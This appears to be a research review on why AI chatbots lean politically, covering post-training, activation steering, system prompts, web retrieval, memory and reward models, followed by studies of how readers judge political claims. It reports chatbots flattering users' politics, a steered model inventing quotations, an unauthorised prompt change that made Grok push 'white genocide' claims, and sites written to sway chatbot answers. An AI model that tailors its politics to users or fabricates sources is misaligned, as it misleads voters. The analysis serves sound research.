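A score of zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1. The three Western models moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Of the other three Chinese models, two moved towards China and one slightly away.

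Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction we would expect from their makers' countries. That count alone is weak evidence, because chance would produce such a lopsided result about one time in eight. But Qwen's shift is far too large to be chance, and Alibaba's post-training is the obvious explanation.

The paper's title still overstates the finding. The experiment traces the change to post-training but can't show whether the raters, the example answers or company rules on sensitive subjects caused it. Bladon and Bent also concede that the base models may have had preferences their questions didn't reveal. The results for Mistral, the French model, complicate the idea that post-training teaches models to side with their makers' countries. Its chat version scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, though the English score is unreliable because the model gave the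 two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9%.

Post-training seems to affect opinions about domestic policy differently, by strengthening a lean the base model already has. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the finished version, but less strongly on most issues. These results are compatible with Bladon and Bent's, because the web is full of opinions about welfare and migration but has much less guidance on who was right in an invented dispute over airspace. A base model may therefore have no firm preference in such a dispute for post-training to strengthen.

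Post-training may not push every model in the same direction. In AlDahoul and Zaki's test, its effect on trust in Democratic and Republican posters varied between models. Researchers still need to separate the effects of the different parts of post-training, including reward models, which may score left-leaning answers higher even when developers train them only on truthfulness data.

### A partisan direction inside a model

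Comparing checkpoints can show when slant appears, but not how the model produces it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each of the model's 32 layers represents the text processed so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam recorded these lists for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A simple classifier then learned a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicted whether the author was a Republican or a Democrat.

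The weights define a direction, and the further a tweet's list of numbers lies along that direction, the more Republican the tweet looks. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly for only 64.4% of the tweets. The model therefore contained more information about party than its answers revealed.

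Tam then altered the numbers while the model was writing. If *h* is the list of numbers and *w* is the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, removing the partisan part gives

*h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

and pushing the model towards one party means adding or subtracting a multiple of *w*. Suppose there were only two numbers, with *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0). Removing the partisan part would leave (0, 4). A push of 20% of *h*'s length, which is 5, would give (4, 4) in one direction and (2, 4) in the other. Tam's pushes were 15–30% of *h*'s length.

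The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed to the left, and with a prediction of "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. It attributed the second quotation to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam couldn't find a source for that quotation, or for many others that the model attributed to real people who plausibly held those views. Pushing the model along the direction can therefore produce false claims as well as slanted ones. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan part, so it can make up sources without a partisan push.

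The experiment shows that changing one direction in the model's activity can change the politics of what it writes. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary answers. Any model that predicts political text well has to distinguish Republican language from Democratic, so even a perfectly neutral model could contain the same direction. Tam produced the changes by adjusting the model's activity, not through users' messages, so they don't establish Tam's conclusion that the model infers its user's party and tailors its answers to it.

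Removing the partisan part comes closest to testing what causes the slant in ordinary answers, and it didn't make them neutral. The model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", a conservative view, and warned that repealing Obamacare would lead to a public health crisis, a liberal one. This suggests that the slant doesn't depend mainly on this direction. Some pushes also failed, as when Tam pushed the model to the right on Obamacare and it listed medical charities that opposed repeal. Partisanship probably involves more than one direction, as Tam acknowledges. The experiment used only the finished model, so it can't show which training stage created this direction.

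### Developers' instructions

Developers can change a chatbot's politics by rewriting its system prompt, without retraining the model. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

A developer's deliberate changes can move a model's answers in different political directions on different topics. In July 2025, Elon Musk said he was "working on fixing" Grok's perceived wokeness. The *New York Times* put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of the chatbot, and FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises the results. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. They had also moved it to the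 left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The tests can't separate the effect of new instructions from that of other changes xAI made in the same updates.

Instructions change some models' political answers more than others'. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) used system prompts to tell models to answer yes-or-no questions as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant. Most models, including GPT-4.1, changed few of their answers, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano changed many. Putting four politically consistent example answers in the user's message was more effective at shifting answers, particularly on economic questions and with larger and newer models. Newer models may therefore be easier for both developers and users to steer.

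### What a chatbot finds on the web

In October 2026 the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races. The prompt required them to name one candidate without hedging, and both could search the web. Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time, and GPT recommended the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

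Those percentages leave out refusals. The table uses counts from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), which took them from Convovo's published data on 479 races, with three answers per race.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok recommended the Republican in 66% of all its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 75%. The two models also drew on different sources. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

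Convovo then repeated the question for 30 races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races, chose the Republican in one and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a larger test without search, where the prompt listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused on all three tries in 441 of 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concludes that GPT's choice comes largely from its weights (the numbers it learned in training), whereas Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

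Parikh is probably right about GPT, but the evidence on Grok has another possible explanation. Grok looked for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT looked for their positions on healthcare and abortion. Grok also relied on a Christian voter guide. Its training or instructions could have led it to make these choices. Convovo found that a request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens that users could not see or remove, and these might contain such instructions. Researchers could test how much the pages themselves matter by giving each model the pages that the other had found. If Grok still recommended Republicans after reading GPT's pages, its sources would not be the main cause.

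The test is also unusual. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the same question, though Parikh says simple prompts could get around the refusals. OpenAI objects that the question doesn't reflect how people normally use ChatGPT. Grok behaved differently when asked more ordinary questions. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five models a simple, open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. Grok relied on the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources on the same question and day. The sources a chatbot retrieves therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

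Even a neutral search can return slanted material, because some people write websites for chatbots to find. The Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI, appeared in 22% of ChatGPT's answers about the election and 75% of Microsoft Copilot's. These figures come from *Washington Post* tests that Werdmuller (2026) quotes in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*. Claude relied on non-profit voter guides at first but was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round of tests.

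Democrats have benefited from similar sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was citing a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR tested (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). One site, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it put him first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan".

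That claim could well be true, since someone had published 16 articles about McCann. It would still be slanted, because it favors the candidate whose supporters wrote the most for chatbots to find. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because a chatbot might use the Ballot Brief only to confirm the date of an election.

Limits on what a chatbot can read may also slant its answers without anyone planning it. Before Japan's election in February 2026, five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to invented voters with left-leaning views. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to the sources the models could access.

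### Who is asking

ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. To measure the effect of memory, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. Every question was asked through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

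That shift is small, a little under 0.1 points on the audit's scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). If it were the same size for both parties, memory would move answers to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican about 0.2 standard deviations apart. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers seem to differ in emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone. These results are preliminary, and an average can hide large changes. For example, one Democrat in Michigan got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it.

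An answer that moves towards the user's politics can also move closer to neutral. A Republican in Ohio who asked whom to vote for got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. If ChatGPT leans left by default, a small shift towards the user's politics will make its answers more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats.

All the users in the audit asked questions written by the researchers. In real conversations, people also reveal their politics through their choice of words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in such words, for example "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' positions differed between the two wordings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The change of words reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models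 with downloadable weights and 4.2% for the three commercial ones.

Adding a one-sided premise to the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points. Part of this effect is harmless, because a model may agree that immigration strains public services without changing its position on how many immigrants to admit. Models also shifted their answers towards the politics of users who described themselves as liberal or conservative, and these labels had a far larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

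Political flattery of this kind may come from both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns that text containing "illegal immigrants" tends to continue with conservative views. In post-training, it may learn that people prefer answers they agree with. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest both mechanisms, but they didn't design their experiment to separate them.

### Which causes matter most?

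Pretraining text is the best explanation for the lean that most models share. Companies in the United States, China and France use different raters and rules, yet when their models have to choose a side on domestic policy, the answers are mostly left of centre by American standards. The companies also train their models on largely similar web text, which leans left in every collection Ceron and colleagues examined. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also train models on other models' answers, which could spread the effects of one company's post-training to its competitors' models.

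AI companies train their models on similar web text, so that text can't easily explain why OpenAI's models have often seemed much more left-leaning than Google's, or why Grok changed so much in two years. Post-training and instructions are more likely causes of those differences. Rozado moved a model to a chosen political position with a small amount of selected text, which shows that a developer can overcome the influence of the pretraining text without replacing it.

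Retrieval produced the largest change in a single test, in which Grok went from nearly always refusing to choose to usually recommending Republicans. Retrieval matters only when a chatbot searches, but the questions that prompt a search are often the ones where readers most need facts, such as what a candidate has promised. The direction of the slant it adds is also the hardest to predict, because supporters of either party can publish pages for chatbots to find.

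Memory had the smallest measured effect, and it can't by itself explain an average lean to the left. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot, and its answers shift equally far toward each group's views, the shifts cancel out on average, though each group would still read a slightly different account of the same election.

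## Does training a model to be truthful make it lean left?

Developers use part of post-training to make models more truthful. If that training also pushed models to the left, removing the lean could make them less accurate. Fulay and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, when they found that reward models trained on plain facts scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. But their experiment doesn't show that truthfulness caused the lean, and no published study appears to have repeated it on newer models.

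### Reward models trained on facts

The experiment followed up a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models tended to lean right and moved left after further training. Developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so any of the three could have caused the move. Fulay and colleagues first tested three existing reward models trained on people's preferences, and all three scored left-leaning statements higher. To isolate truthfulness, they then trained their own reward models on four sets of true and false statements.

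| Training data | A true statement | A false statement |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (facts drawn from Wikipedia) | Usain Bolt is a sprinter | Usain Bolt can't take part in any sport |
| SciQ (science questions) | Ozone shields the planet from ultraviolet light | Ozone shields the planet from pollution |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Very few books are still banned in Spain | *Ulysses* is banned in Spain |
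| Statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun |

The researchers started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each pair of statements, training adjusted the model to give the true one a higher score. The researchers used four datasets, which made 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and trained each combination five times on different splits of the data.

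They then had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic in each pair. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. This is weaker evidence than 11 independent results would be, because all 12 combinations share the same test statements and the same family of base models, and a quirk in either could skew most of the results the same way.

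### Labour unions and taxes

The direction of the lean varied by topic. To measure this, Fulay and colleagues fitted a regression to the scores from all 12 combinations:

score = model + topic + *R*(*a* + *b*ₜ)

Here *R* is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The main effect, *a*, is the gap between the scores of right-leaning and left-leaning statements on a reference topic, and *b*ₜ is how much the gap on topic *t* differs from it. A negative gap means the left-leaning statements scored higher. Adding *a*, which was −0.050, to *b*ₜ gives a gap of −0.182 − 0.050 = −0.232 on labour unions and 0.081 − 0.050 = +0.031 on taxation.

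| Topic | Topic term | Gap (right minus left) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.074 | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | −0.111 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | −0.066 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | +0.151 |

Left-leaning statements scored higher on ten of the 15 listed topics and right-leaning statements on five, although the gaps for three of those five (education, healthcare and higher education) were very close to zero. The gaps are also modest. Under the formula that developers normally use to train reward models, the chance of ranking the right-leaning statement first is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap)), or about 44% for labour unions, 51% for taxation and 54% for the death penalty.

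Pooling the models adds some uncertainty. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) point out in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that every reward model has its own scale. The regression adjusts for each model's average score but not for how widely its scores vary, so the models whose scores vary most have the most influence on the gaps.

### Four possible causes

The training data might have contained some left-leaning claims. Fulay and colleagues searched it for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training, so it can't explain much of the lean. But their search would have missed facts that are political only by association. One of the generated statements is that the continents once formed a single supercontinent, which people who think the Earth is under 10,000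 years old would reject.

True statements and left-leaning ones might also share a style. Several of FEVER's falsehoods contain the word "only", and a model that learned to score statements with that word lower would also give a lower score to "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman". To test this, the researchers trained a simple program that uses only single words and sequences of two or three words. It leaned the same way as the Pythia models when trained on the generated statements, but showed no consistent lean when trained on the other three datasets.

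Wording is therefore a likely cause of the left lean in one of the four datasets. But such a simple program can't detect every kind of style. In TruthfulQA, true answers are often cautious and false ones are often sweeping, such as "All Canadians are straight". A large model could learn to reward caution in general, which would favour the left if GPT-3.5 had written more sweeping statements for the right than for the left.

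A third possibility is that Pythia had already learned during pretraining to associate accurate text with left-leaning text. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps much of what that model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

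Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models and needed roughly 100,000 pairs of answers to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. The generated dataset in the Pythia experiment had about 2,000 pairs, so pretraining could easily have influenced the scores. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on policy issues also tend to match those in their training text. But Christian and colleagues studied values such as love and freedom, not party politics, so their results show only that a political lean could survive training in the same way.

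Training a model on a narrow topic can bring out its political associations with that topic. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about music that favoured country songs and mentioned no parties or policies. On a set of prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, its average extremism score rose from 0.09 to 0.65 out of 1. GPT-4.1 had presumably learned in earlier training that people who recommend country music are more often conservative.

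Finally, left-leaning statements might be more accurate. Republicans on American social media do seem to have shared more misleading material than Democrats in recent years. But if accuracy caused the lean, climate change should show one of the largest gaps, because one side more often rejects settled science. It ranked sixth of 15 topics, and labour unions, where people disagree mostly about values, ranked first. MIT News' *Study* (2024) lists climate among the topics with an especially strong bias, but that description fits the reward models trained on people's preferences much better than those trained on facts.

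Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 false, pseudoscientific answers about food safety. Its extremism score rose about equally on hard-right prompts (from 0.09 to 0.63) and hard-left ones (from 0.11 to 0.60). If the model associated truth with the left, we might expect training on falsehoods to push it to the right, so this result is weak evidence that it doesn't. The evidence is weak because extremism isn't the same as a political lean and the answers were pseudoscientific in tone as well as false.

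Associations from pretraining are the most likely of the four causes, with some contribution from style. Fulay and colleagues, however, do not reach a conclusion about the source of the lean.

### A missing comparison

The truthfulness of the training data may not have caused the lean. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), Kamal, Prakash and colleagues further trained four small models on eight datasets, four political and four not, and gave them the test about 2,700 times. The political datasets changed the models' scores significantly in 24 of 32 comparisons, and the neutral ones did so in 26. Further training of almost any kind can apparently shift a model's measured politics, at least on a test as unstable as this one.

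Two more runs of the Pythia experiment would help show whether rewarding truth caused the models to lean left. In one, the researchers would shuffle the labels so that half of the statements marked "true" were false. If the models still leaned left just as consistently, truth would not be the cause. In the other, they would swap the labels and reward falsehoods. If truth was the cause, those models should lean right.

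### Policies are not facts

The statements "Paid family leave should be mandated by law" and "Paid family leave should be voluntary" are neither true nor false, so even a perfect truth detector could not choose between them. A reward model still scores both, because it gives every text a score. A high score means that a statement shares some features with the true statements in the training data, not that the model has found the policy to be correct.

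Many of the political statements contain factual claims, but the claims supporting each side aren't always equally good. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for affordable public transport "to reduce traffic congestion and air pollution". The right-leaning one calls for minimising investment in public transport but gives no reason, and few conservatives would consider that their best argument. A model could rate the first statement higher because it includes a plausible claim about traffic.

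GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and the right-leaning statements, and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing. When Fulay and colleagues had a small language model classify the statements, it rated the left-leaning ones 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative. A better test would pair factual claims that favor the left with equally well-supported ones that favor the right.

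The scores also don't show what a chatbot would write after training with such a reward model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in many earlier studies may come from forced-choice questions, which rule out a balanced answer. The Pythia experiment has a similar limit because it scored only one-sided statements. If a balanced answer scored higher than either statement, training would teach the chatbot to give balanced answers.

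A reward model's scores can also change with the question. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether reward models could pick the more pleasant of two situations. One highly ranked model was right 42% of the time with a generic prompt and 69% of the time when the prompt asked for a pleasant situation. "Universal basic income discourages work" might likewise score differently as an answer to "Tell me something true" than to "What should the government do?"

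### Evidence from newer models

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) is the nearest thing to a newer test. The researchers recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed true and false statements based on uncontroversial Wikipedia articles, and used it to train three classifiers to tell the two apart. On new statements of the same kind, the classifiers were right 94–99% of the time. The researchers then applied the classifiers to 360 disputed claims about subjects such as election fraud, climate change and COVID-19. They expected liberals to endorse half of these claims and conservatives the other half.

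The classifiers rated most of the liberal claims as true, and one classifier gave those claims a median probability of 86% of being true. Unlike statements about paid leave, these are claims of fact, so part of this result may reflect accuracy. For example, a good classifier should reject the conservative claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election.

When Kozlowski and colleagues told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median probability for the same liberal claims fell below 50% on all three classifiers, although the classifiers had not changed. Accuracy can't explain this drop, so what the classifiers detect as "true" depends partly on whose views the model is expressing. This fits the explanation by association better than a fixed link between truth and the left.

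Some evidence from models other than reward models also supports the trend with size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to a German voter guide with the parties' positions and found that larger models were closer to left-leaning parties. Luca Rettenberger, one of the researchers, has a simpler explanation than truthfulness for such results. He told Communications of the ACM that developers typically train models to be as uncontroversial as possible, and that right-leaning views are often more contentious.

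### Is a left lean inevitable?

Some researchers don't regard the lean as a fault. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) starts from the common aim of making models helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and discrimination, which is a progressive priority. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, which puts a model at odds with denial of climate change or of vacc$efficacy, views that are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who want to remove the lean are in effect arguing against safety training.

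The premise about honesty is sound for some claims, since an honest model has to reject climate denial, whoever believes it. But it also has to reject false claims from the left, such as the claim that government funding per college student has fallen since 2000. Most tests of chatbots' politics use policy questions, and honesty doesn't determine whether to abolish the Electoral College. Hagendorff cites the Pythia experiment as evidence that truthfulness training increases a left lean, but the experiment is too weak to show that this must happen.

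Conservatives can object that they care about harm too. Many oppose abortion because they think it kills a child, want long prison sentences to protect victims of crime, and oppose a higher minimum wage because poor people might lose their jobs. Whether "avoid harm" favours the left therefore depends on whose harm someone decides to count and how much weight they give it.

A liberal might rightly reply that some cases are not so open. A chatbot that helped people harass a minority for the sake of balance would be worse and no more neutral. But most conservatives would agree with that. Hagendorff describes the values behind harmlessness as a human-rights "consensus" in liberal democracies. If conservatives share that consensus, a model that follows it isn't leaning left.

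Hagendorff concedes that developers leave out values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. A conservative would say this defeats the argument, because a lean that results from leaving values out is a choice. Liberals can defend the choice on the grounds that people of every religion use the same chatbot and it can't defer to all of their sacred norms at once, whereas nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. This may be a good reason to leave sanctity out, but it's a political argument that developers would have to win, not a technical fact about safe models.

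The paper also cites research that links left-wing governments with lower inequality, better public health and less militarisation. A conservative would have picked other outcomes, such as economic growth or success in deterring enemies, so choosing these ones assumes much of what the research is cited to prove.

The left lean of existing models doesn't look inevitable either. The Manhattan Institute found that most of the chatbots it compared leaned left, but to varying degrees. American readers rated OpenAI's models as far more slanted than Google's, yet ChatGPT and Gemini each gave 19 wrong answers on the 100-question Just Facts quiz. That is one flawed quiz, and it tested later versions than the ones readers rated, so it can't settle the matter. But it gives no sign that Google, whose models were rated more neutral, had sacrificed accuracy.

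The lean can reverse within one country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss politics. The models' answers were closer to left-wing parties on a questionnaire about general principles, but closer to centre-right parties on specific bills from referendums. This is probably because the models rejected more proposals once the trade-offs were concrete, while left-wing parties support more proposals for change. A harmless model can therefore look left-wing when it sympathizes with a principle but conservative when it is cautious about a new law.

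### When truth and neutrality conflict

Fulay and colleagues flagged only a few training questions as potentially partisan. One asks what is primarily to blame for recent global warming, and the answer is "human actions". An accurate chatbot can't be neutral on this question if neutrality means equal treatment, because it would have to give natural causes the same space and confidence as human ones. If neutrality means taking the midpoint of public opinion, it conflicts with accuracy wherever the public is mistaken, but there is no conflict if it means following the weight of evidence.

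A developer who has to choose between an accurate answer and one that both parties like should choose the accurate one. The political drawback is smaller than it seems, because the cause of warming doesn't determine what to do about it. One test pair contrasts the claim that clean energy investment will create jobs with the claim that subsidies "distort the market". Both claims are consistent with the fact that humans are warming the planet, so a chatbot can be firm about the cause and stay neutral on subsidies.

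Basic income is a harder case because the facts are less settled. Suppose people who received $200 a month in one trial worked as much as before, while people who received $1,000 a month in another worked two hours less a week. "Basic income discourages work" would then be false of the first trial and true of the second. An honest answer would include both results, which would also give each side the support its evidence deserves. Whether financial security is worth two hours of work a week is a value judgement that truthfulness training can't settle.

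Truth and neutrality can still conflict over what an answer leaves out. Stray and colleagues, who measure neutrality by how much both camps approve of an answer, note that adding one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval. An answer might therefore win more approval by omitting a trial that one camp dislikes. Training on true and false statements wouldn't prevent this, because a chatbot that mentioned only the $200 trial would say nothing false.

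## What makes readers judge a political claim to be true?

People are fairly good at telling true political headlines from false ones, and about equally good whichever party a headline favors. But they are more likely to believe headlines that favor their own party, whether true or false. Researchers disagree about whether this is caused by wishful thinking or by the different beliefs the two sides start with. An AI byline affects belief less than the party a headline favors, and readers often accept a chatbot's verdict even when they think its politics differ from theirs.

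### Discernment and partisan bias

In a typical experiment, people rate the accuracy of true and false headlines. A headline is politically congruent if it favors the reader's own side and incongruent if it favors the other. Suppose a group of readers believes the following shares of the headlines.

| Headlines | True ones believed | False ones believed | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
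| Congruent | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Incongruent | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 40% |

The difference between the two belief rates measures truth discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is 40 points in both rows, so these readers discern truth equally well in congruent and incongruent news. Their average belief is 20 points higher for congruent news, a gap called partisan belief bias. They judge 70% of the headlines correctly in each row, but most of their mistakes with congruent news are believing false headlines, while most of their mistakes with incongruent news are rejecting true ones.

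Testing this group with only false headlines would give belief rates of 40% for its own side's headlines and 20% for the other side's, which could be mistaken for gullibility about its own side. Testing it with only true headlines would give rates of 80% and 60%, which could be mistaken for better knowledge of its own side.

Many researchers use signal detection theory to separate discernment from bias. It assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to a reader, who believes the ones above some threshold. Discernment is the distance between true and false headlines in plausibility:

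*d*′ = *z*(share of true headlines believed) − *z*(share of false headlines believed)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the congruent headlines, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.4) is −0.25, so *d*′ is 1.09. For the incongruent ones, *d*′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), also 1.09. Only the threshold differs, because these readers demand more plausibility from news that suits the other side.

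### What the meta-analyses found

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 research articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. In the 31 samples where researchers had varied the political side of the news, whether it matched readers' own politics had no statistically significant effect on how well they told true news from false (0.08). But readers were much more sceptical of news that didn't match their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay define scepticism as readers' average error on true news minus their average error on false news.

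Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found the same pattern in the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 participants made 256,337 judgements and got 68% right. Participants were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their side, but the political match had no clear effect on how well they told true headlines from false ones.

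Both estimates of the effect on discernment are slightly above zero, but their margins of error only just include zero. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (2023), an experiment with politicians' statements, detected a small improvement in discernment for congruent statements (0.08), compared with an effect of 0.66 on overall belief. People are probably slightly better at telling true from false among their own side's claims, perhaps because they know more about them, but their bias toward believing those claims is much larger.

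Partisan bias is about equally strong among liberals and conservatives. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto et al. (2018) combined earlier studies and found average correlations of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

Discernment differs more between the parties. Sultan and colleagues found Democrats clearly better at it than Republicans. The choice of headlines alone could create such a gap. Suppose supporters of both parties believe headlines at the rates in the table, but all the true headlines in a test suit Democrats and all the false ones suit Republicans. Democrats would believe 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones, and Republicans 60% and 40%. Democrats would then seem three times as discerning (a difference of 60 points against 20), although both groups judge news the same way. Sultan and colleagues controlled for whether a headline suits the reader's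 party, which should remove much of this distortion, so some of the gap is probably real. They suggest that Republicans' greater exposure to unreliable websites may contribute to it.

Headline choice affects the overall results too. Most researchers take their false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which may pick unusually blatant falsehoods. In three papers that instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, Pfänder and Altay found lower discernment and a tendency to believe too much. PsyPost's *Troubling study shows politics can trump truth to a surprising degree* describes an experiment in which people's ratings depended more on whether a headline suited their politics than on whether it was true. The most biased participants were those who thought their own side was the objective one. Choosing absurd falsehoods can make truth look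 more important, while choosing fiercely partisan stories can do the same for politics, so no single ratio between the two holds for all news.

### Wishful thinking or different starting points?

Partisan belief bias could come from motivated reasoning, in which people distort how they process information to reach a conclusion they like, or from prior beliefs alone. Somebody who has concluded over many years that a party's politicians are honest has a reason to doubt a report that one of them took a bribe, even if they don't want the report to be false.

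Two readers can see the same evidence, interpret it without distortion, and still disagree about whether a claim is true because they started with different beliefs. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds a reader already gave a claim by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a newspaper reports that a governor misused public money, and readers agree that it is four times as likely to print this story if it is true as if it is false. Ann starts with even odds, so she moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. Ben starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so he moves to 4 to 9, or 31%.

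Suppose Carl would put the odds at even, like Ann, if he were unbiased, but his fondness for the governor makes him divide the odds by nine whenever he thinks about the subject. He would report 10% before reading the story and 31% after it, just like Ben. Little proves a general version of this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. In his model, for every person with a motive, there is a possible unbiased person who started from different beliefs and responds identically to any evidence. Comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same news therefore can't show whether they have such motives or only started from different beliefs.

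Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that two of the most common experimental designs alter more than the reader's motive. In one, researchers describe the same study as having reached either a welcome or an unwelcome result. But a person who already has evidence that gun laws save lives has a reason to suspect the methods of a study that found the opposite. In the other, researchers attribute the same statement to a politician from one party or the other, which changes both whom the reader would be agreeing with and how reliable the statement seems.

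Familiarity could also explain some or all of the congruence effect. Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to call a headline true if they recognised it, and they point out that people may recognise more of their own side's news.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) found that participants trusted messages more when they suited their politics, even with prior beliefs held constant. The topics included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Participants first gave their median estimate of a number, the point at which they thought the true figure was equally likely to be higher or lower. They then received a message that their estimate was too high or too low, and judged whether its source was truthful. Because they considered both directions equally likely, their prior beliefs gave them no reason to trust one message more than the other.

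This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but it depends on people reporting their true median. Someone who privately expects a higher number would have good reason to trust a message saying their guess was too low. The messages are also artificial, because newspapers don't usually tell readers whether the truth is above or below their own guess.

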